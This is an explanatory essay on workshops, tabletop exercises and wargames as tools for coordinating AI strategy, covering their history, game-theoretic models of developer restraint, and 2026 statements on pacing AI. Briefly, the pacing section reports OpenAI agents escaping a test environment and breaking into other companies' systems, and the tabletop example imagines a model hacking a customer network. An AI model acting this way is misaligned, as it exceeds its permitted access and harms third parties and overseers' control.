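# Convenings and scenario exercises as tools for coordinating AI strategy

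## What convenings and scenario exercises are

In a convening, an organiser brings selected people together to exchange views or reach agreement on a question. Workshops, retreats, dialogues and summits are convenings. A scenario exercise starts from a scenario, a described course of events that need not be likely. Participants discuss what they would do if the events happened, or play the people who would have to respond. Armies, oil companies and emergency services used such exercises long before anyone applied them to AI.

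Convenings and scenario exercises are used to narrow disagreements in AI strategy, the study of how companies, governments and researchers should prepare for much more capable AI. Many of these disagreements concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people can do, or *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A person's estimate of when either will arrive is their *timeline*. Writers use these terms loosely, so two people who both predict 2035 may have different events in mind, and some disputes about timelines are probably about definitions.

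Organisers tend to conflate three claims about their events: that participants found the event useful, that it revealed something true about the world, and that an institution acted differently afterwards. Each claim needs its own evidence, because players can be enthusiastic about a game and still draw the wrong conclusions from it.

### Kinds of convening

An event's purpose is a better guide to what it is than its name, since organisers call almost anything a workshop. The purpose determines who needs to attend and what they should leave with.

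Some convenings exist to share results. Speakers present work, others criticise it, and an absent colleague can read the paper later. Others aim to start collaborations, so the organiser invites people who do not yet work together and leaves much of the timetable empty. Retreats are often like this, and it may take months to see whether one has led to joint projects. A convening can also aim to produce a joint statement. Someone circulates a draft, participants argue over the wording, and those who find the result acceptable sign it. Biologists did something close to this for recombinant DNA at Asilomar in 1975. Summits are for negotiation. Delegates carry instructions, and their agreement commits the government or company they represent. In dialogues, officials or former officials often talk without a mandate, so they can try out a position without committing anyone to it.

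*Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which issues national guidance on exercises, makes a related distinction. A seminar mostly informs people about plans and procedures, whereas a workshop has to produce something, such as a new operating procedure or an agreement between towns to help each other. FEMA recommends the broadest possible attendance at a workshop, which makes sense for an evacuation plan but would probably cause a delicate negotiation to fail.

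### Kinds of scenario exercise

The simplest form is the *written scenario*, a text that people read and use to guide their thinking. In a *discussion workshop*, participants meet to discuss a scenario as themselves. A *tabletop exercise* is a facilitated discussion in which participants respond to an unfolding fictional crisis, usually in assigned roles. In a *role-play game*, players make moves, a game master or a set of rules determines the results, and those results change what happens next.

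| Form | Do participants take roles? | Do their choices change what happens next? |
|---|---|---|
| Written scenario | No, it has only readers | No |
| Discussion workshop | No, they speak as themselves | No |
| Tabletop exercise | Usually | Not in basic ones, to some extent in advanced ones |
| Role-play game | Yes | Yes |

Tabletop exercises and games overlap. In what FEMA calls a basic tabletop, the scenario stays constant and the group works through a list of problems. In a more advanced one, prepared messages change the scenario during the exercise, and the facilitator takes the players' decisions into account. For games, FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) allows designers to script the consequences of each move beforehand or decide them during play. Players' choices matter in both cases, but a scripted game can only reach outcomes its designers anticipated.

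*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an open game. Players take roles such as a head of government or a company executive, and play four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. In each turn they negotiate, then act in private and in public, and the facilitator tells them how the world has changed. Players should mostly do what their character would plausibly do, without being too timid. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening in reality. The paper defines role-play partly by its purpose, which is to predict a possible future under given strategies. Role-play doesn't require that purpose, since a group can play to learn or to find new questions without predicting anything.

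### One turn of a tabletop exercise

Suppose a ministry wants to find out how quickly it and two AI companies would tell each other about a dangerous failure. Twelve people take part, sitting four to a table.

The facilitator starts with a briefing. She hands out a short manual giving the fictional date, the laws in force and the powers of each role, and she tells the players that they are making decisions in a no-fault setting, as FEMA recommends, so that nobody will suffer for a bad choice. The rest of the story she keeps to herself. (The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2020), withholds its facilitators' handbook from players for the same reason.)

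At nine o'clock in the exercise's fictional time, she gives company A's table a memo about a model that broke into a customer's network overnight while being tested. The memo is an *inject*, new information that the organisers introduce during an exercise. An inject may look like an e-mail or a news article, according to *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024), a review by Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues of research on tabletop exercises in computing. For its larger operational exercises, FEMA has planners list every inject in advance, with its sender, recipient, expected response and the objective it serves.

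Company A has twenty minutes for discussion. Its lawyer wants to confirm the facts before telling anyone. Its head of security points out that company B rents machines from the same cloud provider and may have the same vulnerability. The participants playing the ministry have received no information and are discussing something else, as they would be in a real incident.

Company A's chief executive decides to tell the ministry by noon and not to tell company B, and a note-taker records the choice and the reasons. The next inject is a telephone call from a journalist. In a basic tabletop, the journalist calls regardless of what company A decided. In a more advanced one, the facilitator has two versions of the call ready and picks the one that fits the decision. In a role-play game, company B's players might have heard a rumour, cut off the cloud provider and pressed the ministry for an emergency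 order, and the game master would have had to work out the results on the spot.

After a few such turns, the facilitator stops the story and holds a debrief. She reveals what each table did not know and asks people why they chose as they did. The ministry's players had wrongly assumed that company A was legally required to report within the hour. That finding goes into the *after-action report*, the written record of what participants did, what they found lacking and what they recommend. FEMA adds an improvement plan that sets out the corrective actions.

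Real exercises mostly follow this pattern. Vykopal and colleagues screened 140 papers on computing and related fields and kept 14. Of the eight that described the format in enough detail, seven reported a series of injects that participants did not know beforehand. The exercises lasted from several hours to a few days and had between 20 and 108 trainees. Only six of the 14 papers dealt with evaluating the exercise, and none reported a specific research method for doing so. The review suggests that organisers have put more care into injects than into evaluating their effects, though other fields may do better.

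### Where the methods came from

Exercises of this kind descend from military games. Avin and colleagues date the Prussian game, Kriegsspiel, to the late eighteenth century, and the Prussian army used it to try out tactics during the wars of the 1860s and 1870s. According to the Hoover Institution, wargaming had reached the American armed forces, especially the navy, by 1884. Before the Second World War, the US Naval War College played out a Pacific war against Japan so thoroughly that Admiral Chester Nimitz later said nothing in the real war had surprised him except kamikaze tactics, though this is one commander's recollection after a victory.

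Political gaming began in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history drawn from RAND's archives, compares two rival versions of a "Cold War Game", one built by RAND's mathematicians and the other by its social scientists. The mathematicians wanted a device for testing strategies. Their players jointly ran nineteen countries with five-commodity economies under fixed rules. A table set the damage from a hydrogen bomb, and at the heaviest level the target lost 60% of its capital and 40% of its population. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, thought that expert judgement belonged in building the model and that a player should behave like an "analogue computer". In one game, the American and Soviet sides opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, who ran a synthetic Middle East, then occupied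 them both.

The social scientists, led by Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier, let players use their own judgement again. Specialists formed American, Soviet and Western European teams and could make any move the referees did not rule unreasonable. Teams submitted their moves secretly to the referees, who could leak partial or false versions of them. A "Committee on Nature" added events that no government controls, such as famines or the deaths of important people. These events were a precursor of the modern inject. RAND played the game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Thirteen people, including three senior diplomats, spent nearly all their time that April on the last game.

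No one used nuclear weapons in any of the four plays. W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, recalled that people who called for bold policies in print became cautious once they had to make the decisions. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the contrast with the mathematicians' game to realism, which made players feel the seriousness of their decisions. That may well be right, but the two games also differed in their players, rules and secrecy, and there were too few plays to separate these explanations.

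The purpose of the game was also unsettled. Goldhamer first presented it as a way to clarify issues through discussion, and said it was not a quick way to test strategies. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) lists education and the discovery of research problems among its benefits, but also testing a strategy before real events do. A game has to resemble the world much more closely to test a strategy than to teach a student.

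Davison took the method to MIT, where the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield adopted it. Bloomfield (1959) told the Army War College in *Political Gaming* that grown men playing such games still raised eyebrows. Higher-level games soon followed, including a Berlin crisis game at Camp David less than a month after the Berlin Wall went up in August 1961, with Henry Kissinger among the players. The Hoover Institution credits the idea for that game to the economist Thomas Schelling. RAND traces the Washington–Moscow hotline to a 1961 game, though the claim comes from its own brochure, *A focus on gaming for research*.

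Businesses developed written scenarios instead. Around 1970, planners at Royal Dutch Shell, most famously Pierre Wack, began to write contrasting accounts of the future of oil, including one in which producing countries forced up the price. Managers asked how their present plans would fare in each scenario, without taking roles or making moves. The oil shock of 1973 made the method famous.

Emergency services contributed the practice of setting objectives, using evaluators and following up in writing. The US Department of Homeland Security published the first volume of its exercise guidance in 2002, according to the preface to its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2007). The guidance now covers seminars, tabletop exercises, drills that practise a single function such as evacuation, and full-scale exercises with real vehicles and crews.

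### Schelling's argument for gaming

Schelling gave the best-known argument for playing games in a 1987 chapter, which the economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) quotes at length. He argues that a game can produce insights that careful analysis could not, because nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". He acknowledges that games also hold people's attention and let players try policies they would not yet seriously propose, or mock their own government while playing a role. These benefits do not show that games can produce such insights.

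An analyst planning a blockade can prepare only for the replies she thinks of. Rereading the plan will not reveal the others, because she thinks about it the same way each time. An opposing player has different habits and wants to win, so he may make a move she missed, which she then has to answer.

The argument is sound, but it only shows the value of a second mind, which a hostile reviewer could also provide. Schelling held that games yield insights that discussion cannot. The best case for this is probably that players have to act and then deal with the other side's response, which exposes assumptions a reviewer might never question, such as whether the other side will believe a message. Conversable Economist describes games as closely resembling economic models, since even a supply-and-demand diagram makes people consider causes they would otherwise have missed. If so, games are less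 special than Schelling thought. A surprising move also adds a possibility to the analyst's list without showing how likely it is.

People at RAND argued over the merits of crisis games. Robert Levine, Schelling and William Jones exchanged drafts on the subject in 1964, and Levine republished the whole exchange in 1991 because he felt the issues were still relevant, according to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007).

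### Why people in AI strategy took up these tools

Helmer called wargaming a substitute for experiment, since nobody could drop bombs on armies and factories to see what followed. AGI presents a similar difficulty because it has few close precedents and nobody can run its arrival twice. Avin and colleagues started from the premise that AI researchers had no consensus on the technology's long-term effects or on when these would appear. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, which holds convenings and has run hundreds of games, also names disagreement over timelines, capabilities and risks as part of the problem.

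The other reason is that no single body makes the decisions. Companies choose what to train and release, states choose what to permit or buy, and researchers choose what to publish and whom to work for. Avin and colleagues borrow three conditions from the policy scholar Parson for when role-play suits a problem: the outcome depends on the interacting decisions of several parties, the options are unclear, and large organisations may have to work together. AI strategy meets all three. Convenings also suit this situation because the people whose choices matter may otherwise never talk to each other.

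Scenario exercises still suit AI less well than they suited the Cold War. A Horse of Peas observes that superpower crises suited gaming because two adversaries mattered far more than anyone else and events moved fast enough to put the top leaders in charge. AI is novel, as the nuclear standoff was, but it involves many more actors and plays out over years. In the unstructured games that Avin and colleagues ran, the results of players' actions depended heavily on the facilitator's view of how the world works. No facilitator has experience of AGI, whereas RAND in 1956 could include diplomats with experience of the governments in its games.

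## Two kinds of strategic uncertainty and what a meeting can do about each

*Strategic uncertainty* has two meanings, and a meeting that reduces one kind may not reduce the other. Game theorists use the term for *uncertainty about others' choices*, which means not knowing what other actors will do or what they expect you to do. AI researchers often use it for *uncertainty about what works*, which means not knowing which plan would achieve the result you want.

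Imagine a company that would postpone training a more powerful model if its main rival did the same. Its managers believe a joint delay would be good for both companies, but they can't tell whether the rival would go along with it. Now suppose both companies have delayed and have a year to make their models safer. They could spend it on better tests, methods for reading a model's internal workings, or monitoring models in use. Even if they trusted each other completely, they might not know which of these would prevent a disaster.

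AI safety experts often disagree about what works. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 of them, in 2023 and early 2024, to imagine that their field had averted a catastrophe and to say how. Some pointed to technical solutions, others to regulation or a more basic science of AI. When asked about the field's mistakes, some said it had neglected policy, and others said it had been wrong to campaign for a pause. The sample was small and the interviews are now old. Convergence Analysis, a research group, similarly argues from the poor record of AI forecasting that people in AI governance lack the "strategic clarity" to choose between plans.

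Many problems involve both kinds of uncertainty. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living alongside it in which people keep meaningful agency, and enough stability among competing powers to build that way of living. Designing the first is mostly a question of what works, but stability depends heavily on what each power expects the others to do.

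### Two developers and a threshold

Suppose developers A and B must each decide whether to hold back a risky model or go ahead with it, without seeing the other's decision. A's payoffs, shown below, measure how good each outcome is for A overall. B's payoffs are symmetric.

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4 | 0 |
| A goes ahead | 3 | 3 |

If both developers hold back, each gets 4, the best result. A developer that holds back alone gets 0, because it loses customers and the world gets the risky model anyway. A developer that goes ahead gets 3 whatever the other does.

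Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* to A on average, and going ahead is worth 3, so A should hold back only if *p* is greater than 3/4. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will hold back, holding back is worth 2.4 and A goes ahead. If B reasons the same way, both end up with 3 when they could have had 4, even though neither is reckless or wants to exploit the other.

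A meeting can raise *p*. Suppose B's chief executive tells A's chief executive that B will hold back. A guesses that a developer planning to go ahead would say the same thing one time in three, while a developer planning to hold back would certainly say it. By Bayes' rule, A's probability that B will hold back rises from 60% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 1/3), or about 82%. That is above 3/4, so A now holds back. If A thought every developer would promise this whatever its plans, the probability would stay at 60%, which is too low for A to hold back.

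The threshold is harder to reach with more developers. Suppose A has five rivals, A benefits from restraint only if all five hold back, and their decisions are independent. A then has to be about 94% confident in each of them, since 0.94 to the fifth power is roughly 3/4.

### Why it matters who else heard the promise

B's promise isn't enough, because B also holds back only if it expects A to. A therefore has to consider what B expects, which depends on what B thinks A expects. *Common knowledge* would settle the matter. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

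An intermediary who telephones A and B separately does not create common knowledge. After the calls, each may know that the other is willing to hold back. But A doesn't know whether B got its call, and if B didn't, B may still be nervous enough to go ahead. If the two executives make their promises in the same room, each can see that the other has heard both promises.

The political scientist Michael Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies and widely watched advertisements work partly in this way, because everyone in the audience knows that the others are watching too. He points out that people have often built meeting places as inward-facing circles, where each person can see that the others are paying attention. This is a good argument for holding some meetings in person, though a broadcast statement could have much of the same effect.

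Ariel Rubinstein, in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), showed how much a small gap in common knowledge can matter, at least in theory. To apply his example to the two developers, suppose holding back is worthwhile only if a new monitoring tool works. A knows that it works, but B thinks it probably doesn't and will go ahead unless it hears otherwise. A's computer sends B a message, B's computer automatically confirms it, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does.

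Suppose A receives no confirmation. Either its message or B's confirmation was lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, since B could only send a confirmation if the message arrived. So A thinks B probably hasn't heard and will go ahead. A will hold back only if it is at least 75% confident that B will too. It is less than 50% confident, so it goes ahead.

Now suppose B received the message, confirmed it, and heard nothing more. B's confirmation probably got lost, which would leave A in the position just described, where A goes ahead. So B goes ahead too. The same reasoning applies after each further confirmation, so neither developer holds back however many messages arrive, even though both know that the tool works.

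Rubinstein found the result paradoxical, and people almost certainly don't follow such a chain for twenty steps. The practical lesson is only that private assurances leave some doubt about what the other party has heard, and more of them don't reliably remove it. Publicity can also do harm. If a company refuses to sign a statement in front of its rivals, they all lose confidence at once, and each knows that the others have too.

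### Promises from people who want to be believed

In the game above, a developer that plans to go ahead gets 3 whatever its rival does. It gains nothing from a false promise, so its rival has some reason to believe what it says. Robert Aumann, in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), pointed out that a small change in the payoffs removes this reason.

Suppose that going ahead is worth 3.5 when the other developer holds back, perhaps because the developer that goes ahead wins extra customers. Going ahead is still worth 3 when both do it, and both developers still like joint restraint best. Holding back is worth 4*p* to A, and going ahead is worth 3.5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 0.5*p*. A should hold back only if *p* exceeds 6/7, about 86%, so the promise that raised A's confidence to 82% is no longer enough.

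A also has less reason to trust the promise itself. If B plans to hold back, it wants A to believe so, because then both get 4. If B plans to go ahead, it still wants A to believe it will hold back, because it then gets 3.5 instead of 3. B would make the same promise in either case. Aumann objected that A therefore learns nothing about B's plans from the promise, even though B would be happy to keep it if A held back too.

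Experiments suggest that talk often helps more than Aumann's argument implies, but that his worry is real. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross had students play a game much like the original version above. A safe choice earned 800 points whatever the partner did. A risky choice earned 1,000 if both players made it and 0 otherwise, so a player needed to be 80% confident that the partner would take the risk too. The students played repeatedly with different anonymous partners. Without messages, in the later rounds both players made the safe choice 97% of the time and never both made the risky one. When one player in each pair could announce a non-binding plan, both took the risk 53% of the time, and when both could, they did so 91% of the time. Two-way messages probably worked better because a player who only sends a message still doesn't know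 whether the partner believes it.

Nobody in that game had a reason to lie, because a player who made the safe choice got 800 whatever his partner did. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested payoffs of the kind Aumann had in mind. One player in each pair sent a message about his own choice, either before choosing or after choosing privately. Aumann's objection seems to apply to both versions, but most pairs reached the better outcome when the message came first, and they did so much less often when the choice came first. A likely explanation is that someone who has yet to decide is partly making up his own mind when he makes a promise, whereas someone who has already made the safe choice can only gain by misleading his partner. Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001) let both players send messages, and their results gave Aumann more support. Agreements were more fragile when each player had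 a reason to want the other's restraint whatever he planned to do himself.

Given this order of events, organisers would do better to bring companies together before those companies commit their budgets. But the players in these experiments were mostly students with a few dollars at stake, and nobody knows how well the percentages apply to a company with shareholders and a board.

Now suppose that going ahead while the other holds back is worth 5. A does better by going ahead whether B holds back (5 against 4) or goes ahead (3 against 0), so holding back is worse for A at every value of *p*. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side's best choice leads to a result both like less than mutual restraint. Even if A were certain that B would hold back, A would still do better by going ahead, so in theory talk without enforcement fails.

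People do not always behave this way. Daniel Balliet's 2010 review of experiments on such dilemmas found that communication substantially raised cooperation, and that talking face to face worked better than writing messages. Some people apparently dislike breaking promises enough that doing so is worth less to them than the payoff in the experimenter's table. This dislike may well be weaker in companies than in individuals.

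Enforcement changes the game more dependably. Suppose a developer that breaks an agreement loses 2, through a fine or lost contracts. Going ahead is then worth 3 against a developer that holds back, and 1 against one that goes ahead. Holding back is the better choice if *p* exceeds 1/2, so promises matter again. If outsiders catch only half of the violations, the penalty has to be 4 to have the same effect. Inspection and talk complement each other, because promises are weak without enforcement and developers that face a moderate penalty still need to hear from each other.

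### Pooling what people know

None of this helps developers who trust each other but don't know what to do. For that, they need to combine what they know.

Suppose 16 researchers each estimate how many months a new monitoring tool will take to build, and each is typically wrong by 8 months. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average is typically wrong by only 2 months. But if the researchers have all read the same papers and talked to the same three engineers, their errors are likely to be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two errors, the average is still typically wrong by about 5.8 months, and inviting a thousand more people like them would reduce this only to about 5.7. An organiser who wants a better estimate should look for people with different sources, though they may be harder to find and less comfortable to talk to.

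Deference does similar damage. If the most senior person speaks first and everyone else adjusts their estimates towards hers, 16 estimates may contain little more information than one. Organisers can reduce deference by collecting written estimates before anyone speaks. Olaf Helmer, who helped design the RAND mathematicians' Cold War game, also worked on the Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous estimates over several rounds.

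Even people who want to share what they know often fail to. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was the best on the full evidence. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose him. In other groups, the experimenters gave each member all of the best candidate's bad points but only some of his good ones, though the group as a whole still had everything. Only 18% of those groups chose him. Members mostly discussed the information they already had in common and did not combine the good points scattered among them.

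Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) later combined 65 studies of such tasks and found that groups with scattered information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had all of it. AI meetings may well do worse, because everyone present has probably read the published papers, but only a company's own staff know about its unpublished failures. Company lawyers may also have told employees to withhold information, which the students had no reason to do.

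More discussion does not guarantee agreement either. Convergence Analysis describes a tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and *superforecasters*, people with strong records of prediction, and rewarded them for persuading each other about existential risks. After months of debate, the two groups still disagreed widely about the risk from AI. The debate may still have made some participants more accurate without anyone being able to tell. Even if the groups had agreed, they could have been wrong.

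### From less uncertainty to better coordination

One common case for convenings is that meetings reduce strategic uncertainty, and so improve coordination. Put more fully, the argument needs four premises:

1. The meeting changes what participants expect each other to do.
2. The change is large enough, and in the right direction, to alter what they would choose.
3. The participants can get their organisations to act accordingly.
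4. What they coordinate on is better than what they would otherwise have done.

The argument that a meeting will help companies coordinate often fails at the start, because it is easy to confuse the two meanings of strategic uncertainty. A retreat where researchers learn which safety methods look promising reduces uncertainty about what works, but they may still not know whether a rival company will delay a model. So the retreat alone doesn't show that the companies will now coordinate.

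The premise about direction is also easy to overlook, because knowing more about others can make restraint less likely. In the original game, A would hold back if it was 80% confident that B would too. If A then learns at a meeting that B is certain to go ahead, A will also go ahead. The meeting has reduced A's uncertainty and saved A from ending up with 0, but it has failed anyone who hoped for joint restraint. If going ahead against a restrained rival is worth 5, no change in A's expectations about B will make A hold back.

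The third premise depends on whom the organiser invited. Researchers who would gladly slow down can't promise that their employer will, and officials need a mandate to make promises on behalf of a state.

The last premise reintroduces uncertainty about what works. The payoff of 4 for joint restraint might be the average of 6, if the developers would use the time well, and 2, if they would waste it. If a meeting showed that they would waste it, they should give up on restraint, since going ahead is worth 3. Participants could also persuade each other that a useless delay is valuable and then coordinate on it.

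### The 2026 statements on pacing AI

In 2026, people at the leading AI companies made two prominent attempts to change what their rivals and governments expected of them. Both were public statements rather than meetings, so they provide little evidence about what bringing people together adds, but they do show how much public promises can achieve.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems carry out AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow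 down yet. They wrote that every company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone.

This is a prisoner's dilemma only if a company would rather race ahead of a restrained rival than share the restraint. The signatories did not address that preference, but the commercial stakes suggest that at least some companies have it. If so, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is right to describe this as a classic prisoner's dilemma. The reason it gives, that a company that slows down alone risks defeat, is not enough to show this, because holding back alone is worth 0 in all three versions of the game above, including the one in which a promise is enough.

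The statement created common knowledge of a sort. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. After July, executives at these companies could not easily suppose that only outsiders were concerned about speed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes scenarios about AI, raised his estimate of the chance that companies and governments would choose wisely, largely in response to the statement, but he is an observer rather than a developer deciding whether to hold back.

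Support varied by company. An early count quoted by thezvi, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, puts the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. xAI was absent, which matters if restraint is worthwhile only when everyone joins. In akrolsmir's copy of the signatory list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 267 of 1,134 signatories were anonymous. A rival can learn little from anonymous signatures about who inside a company would argue for restraint.

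The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories also agreed on less than one might assume from their number. One OpenAI employee wrote that the world might soon urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the public would read "emerging risks" as today's security failures, while many signatories meant human extinction. thezvi thinks the vagueness was deliberate and wise because it brought in more signatures. It probably did, but it also meant that nobody could infer from a signature what the signatory would support when the time came.

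In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposing three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company with employee-like access, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments worldwide. He committed Anthropic only to the evaluators. The other two steps depend on other people, and he warned that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

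Aumann's objection applies here. A company that intended to race would still want its rivals to slow down and regulators to relax, so it too would speak in favor of pacing. Letting in outside evaluators is more informative because the company risks them finding something embarrassing and publishing it, although it could let them in and still build at full speed. Evaluators can also check whether a company is keeping its promises, which is why Amodei calls them the key to verifying any later agreement on pace.

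Anthropic acted within five weeks. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space, company hardware and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

OpenAI's version came on 16 November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is to spend four months inside the company, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that covers OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and choose which staff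 its assessors speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but others came to similar conclusions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but also finds that the terms fall short of the pledge.

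So after Altman's public promise, OpenAI did part of what he had promised. The promise may not have been the cause, because OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed later in September. The episode also shows a limit of common knowledge. Everyone had heard Altman promise "employee-level" access, but nobody had agreed on what the phrase meant, so OpenAI could offer much less than Anthropic had. A meeting to settle the definition might have achieved more than another round of endorsements.

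Amodei has since turned to enforcement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes laws that would require embedded evaluators and limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. He still thinks companies can influence each other to behave better, because recruits and customers reward the more careful one. In the game's terms, that would lower the payoff for going ahead. Amodei concedes that this influence is strongest when the careful company is in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company can still have this influence from second place, and that Anthropic's own race to superintelligence leads the others to race too. Both effects are plausible, but neither writer measures them.

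An agreement among American companies would not include China. Amodei wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead and supports restrictions on chip exports, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites the July statement in recommending that the US government use its dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways of verifying compliance.

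All of this concerns uncertainty about others' choices. There is also uncertainty about what works. Amodei claims that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much. Soares doubts that security measures would be any use against a self-improving superintelligence. Even if every developer kept a promise to slow down, they would still have to decide whether Amodei or Soares was right.

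## How convenings on AI are designed and what they have agreed

Organisers make most of the important decisions about a convening before anyone arrives. They need different guests and rules if they want researchers to pool what they know about safety than if they want rival companies to believe each other's promises.

### The question and the guests

Organisers need a question that participants can make progress on in the time available. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, chose four topics for its first AI conference, in Puerto Rico in January 2015: the economy, how and when human-level AI might arrive, what might happen afterwards, and the law. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers postponed until the afternoon questions about what human-level AI would do, so that the morning's speakers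 could concentrate on whether and when anyone would build it. A narrow question keeps people on the same subject, but whatever the organiser leaves out stays unsettled unless someone else takes it up.

A small group of people who already respect each other may reach agreement in a weekend, but they are likely to overlook the same things. Chief executives can make promises that their researchers can't, but for that reason they will probably say little that their lawyers haven't approved.

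### Confidentiality

Many AI meetings use the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute that devised it in 1927. Participants may use anything they hear, but they may not reveal who said it, whom the speaker works for or who else was present. For example, a participant can tell colleagues that a safety test missed a serious flaw, but not which organisation's employee admitted it. Organisers usually punish a breach only by not inviting the person again. The rule protects people less well in a meeting of ten, where outsiders can often guess who said what.

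FLI said that it used the Chatham House Rule in Puerto Rico, but it described a stricter version, under which nobody would share anyone's statements without permission. The ordinary rule would have let guests repeat statements without saying who made them. FLI also kept out the press and, according to the LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI*, did not make the conference public until it was over.

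Secrecy makes it easier for participants to admit a mistake or try out an unpopular view, but it makes the result less useful to anyone who wasn't there. In December 2024, Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation brought together just over 20 people from several countries to discuss how to test AI systems. Their public summary names no speakers and includes a warning that participants do not endorse all of it. Readers can't tell whether any of the "some participants" who wanted early warning systems for dangerous capabilities worked for a company that could build one.

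### Reading, small groups and drafts

Pre-reading keeps the first morning from becoming a lecture. If each guest also writes a short memo, the organiser can see where they disagree and spend the meeting on those points. But busy guests often don't write memos, and those who do may find it harder to change their minds once everyone has read their opinion. If the organiser circulates a draft statement instead, people will mostly argue about what is in it, which gives its author a lot of power.

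In a 90-minute discussion, each person can speak for about eleven minutes at a table of eight, but for less than a minute in a group of 100. However, discussions can vary widely between tables. In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a blogger who attended FLI's second conference says that a Harvard philosopher calmly led his table to what seemed the right answers, while other tables, according to his girlfriend, nearly came to blows over the same text. Small groups also have to report back. In Puerto Rico, the groups talked for up to two and a quarter hours and then shared fifteen minutes for all their reports, so the other groups probably didn't hear most of what was said.

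If a meeting is meant to produce a statement, the organiser has to decide how much agreement to require. Requiring unanimity gives every guest a veto, while requiring only a bare majority produces a text that almost half the guests may reject. The organiser also has to decide what to publish. Outsiders learn much more from a statement with names and vote counts than from the host's summary, but guests who expect their names to be published are likely to be more careful about what they support.

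### Asilomar 1975

The meeting that organisers of AI convenings most often take as a model was about genetics. In 1972, the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a monkey virus to DNA from a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium found in the human gut. Nobody knew how such combinations would behave. Other scientists were alarmed, and Berg held off putting the new molecule into bacteria. According to *Trust in Science*, the worst fears were about bacteria carrying genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or genes from viruses that can cause cancer.

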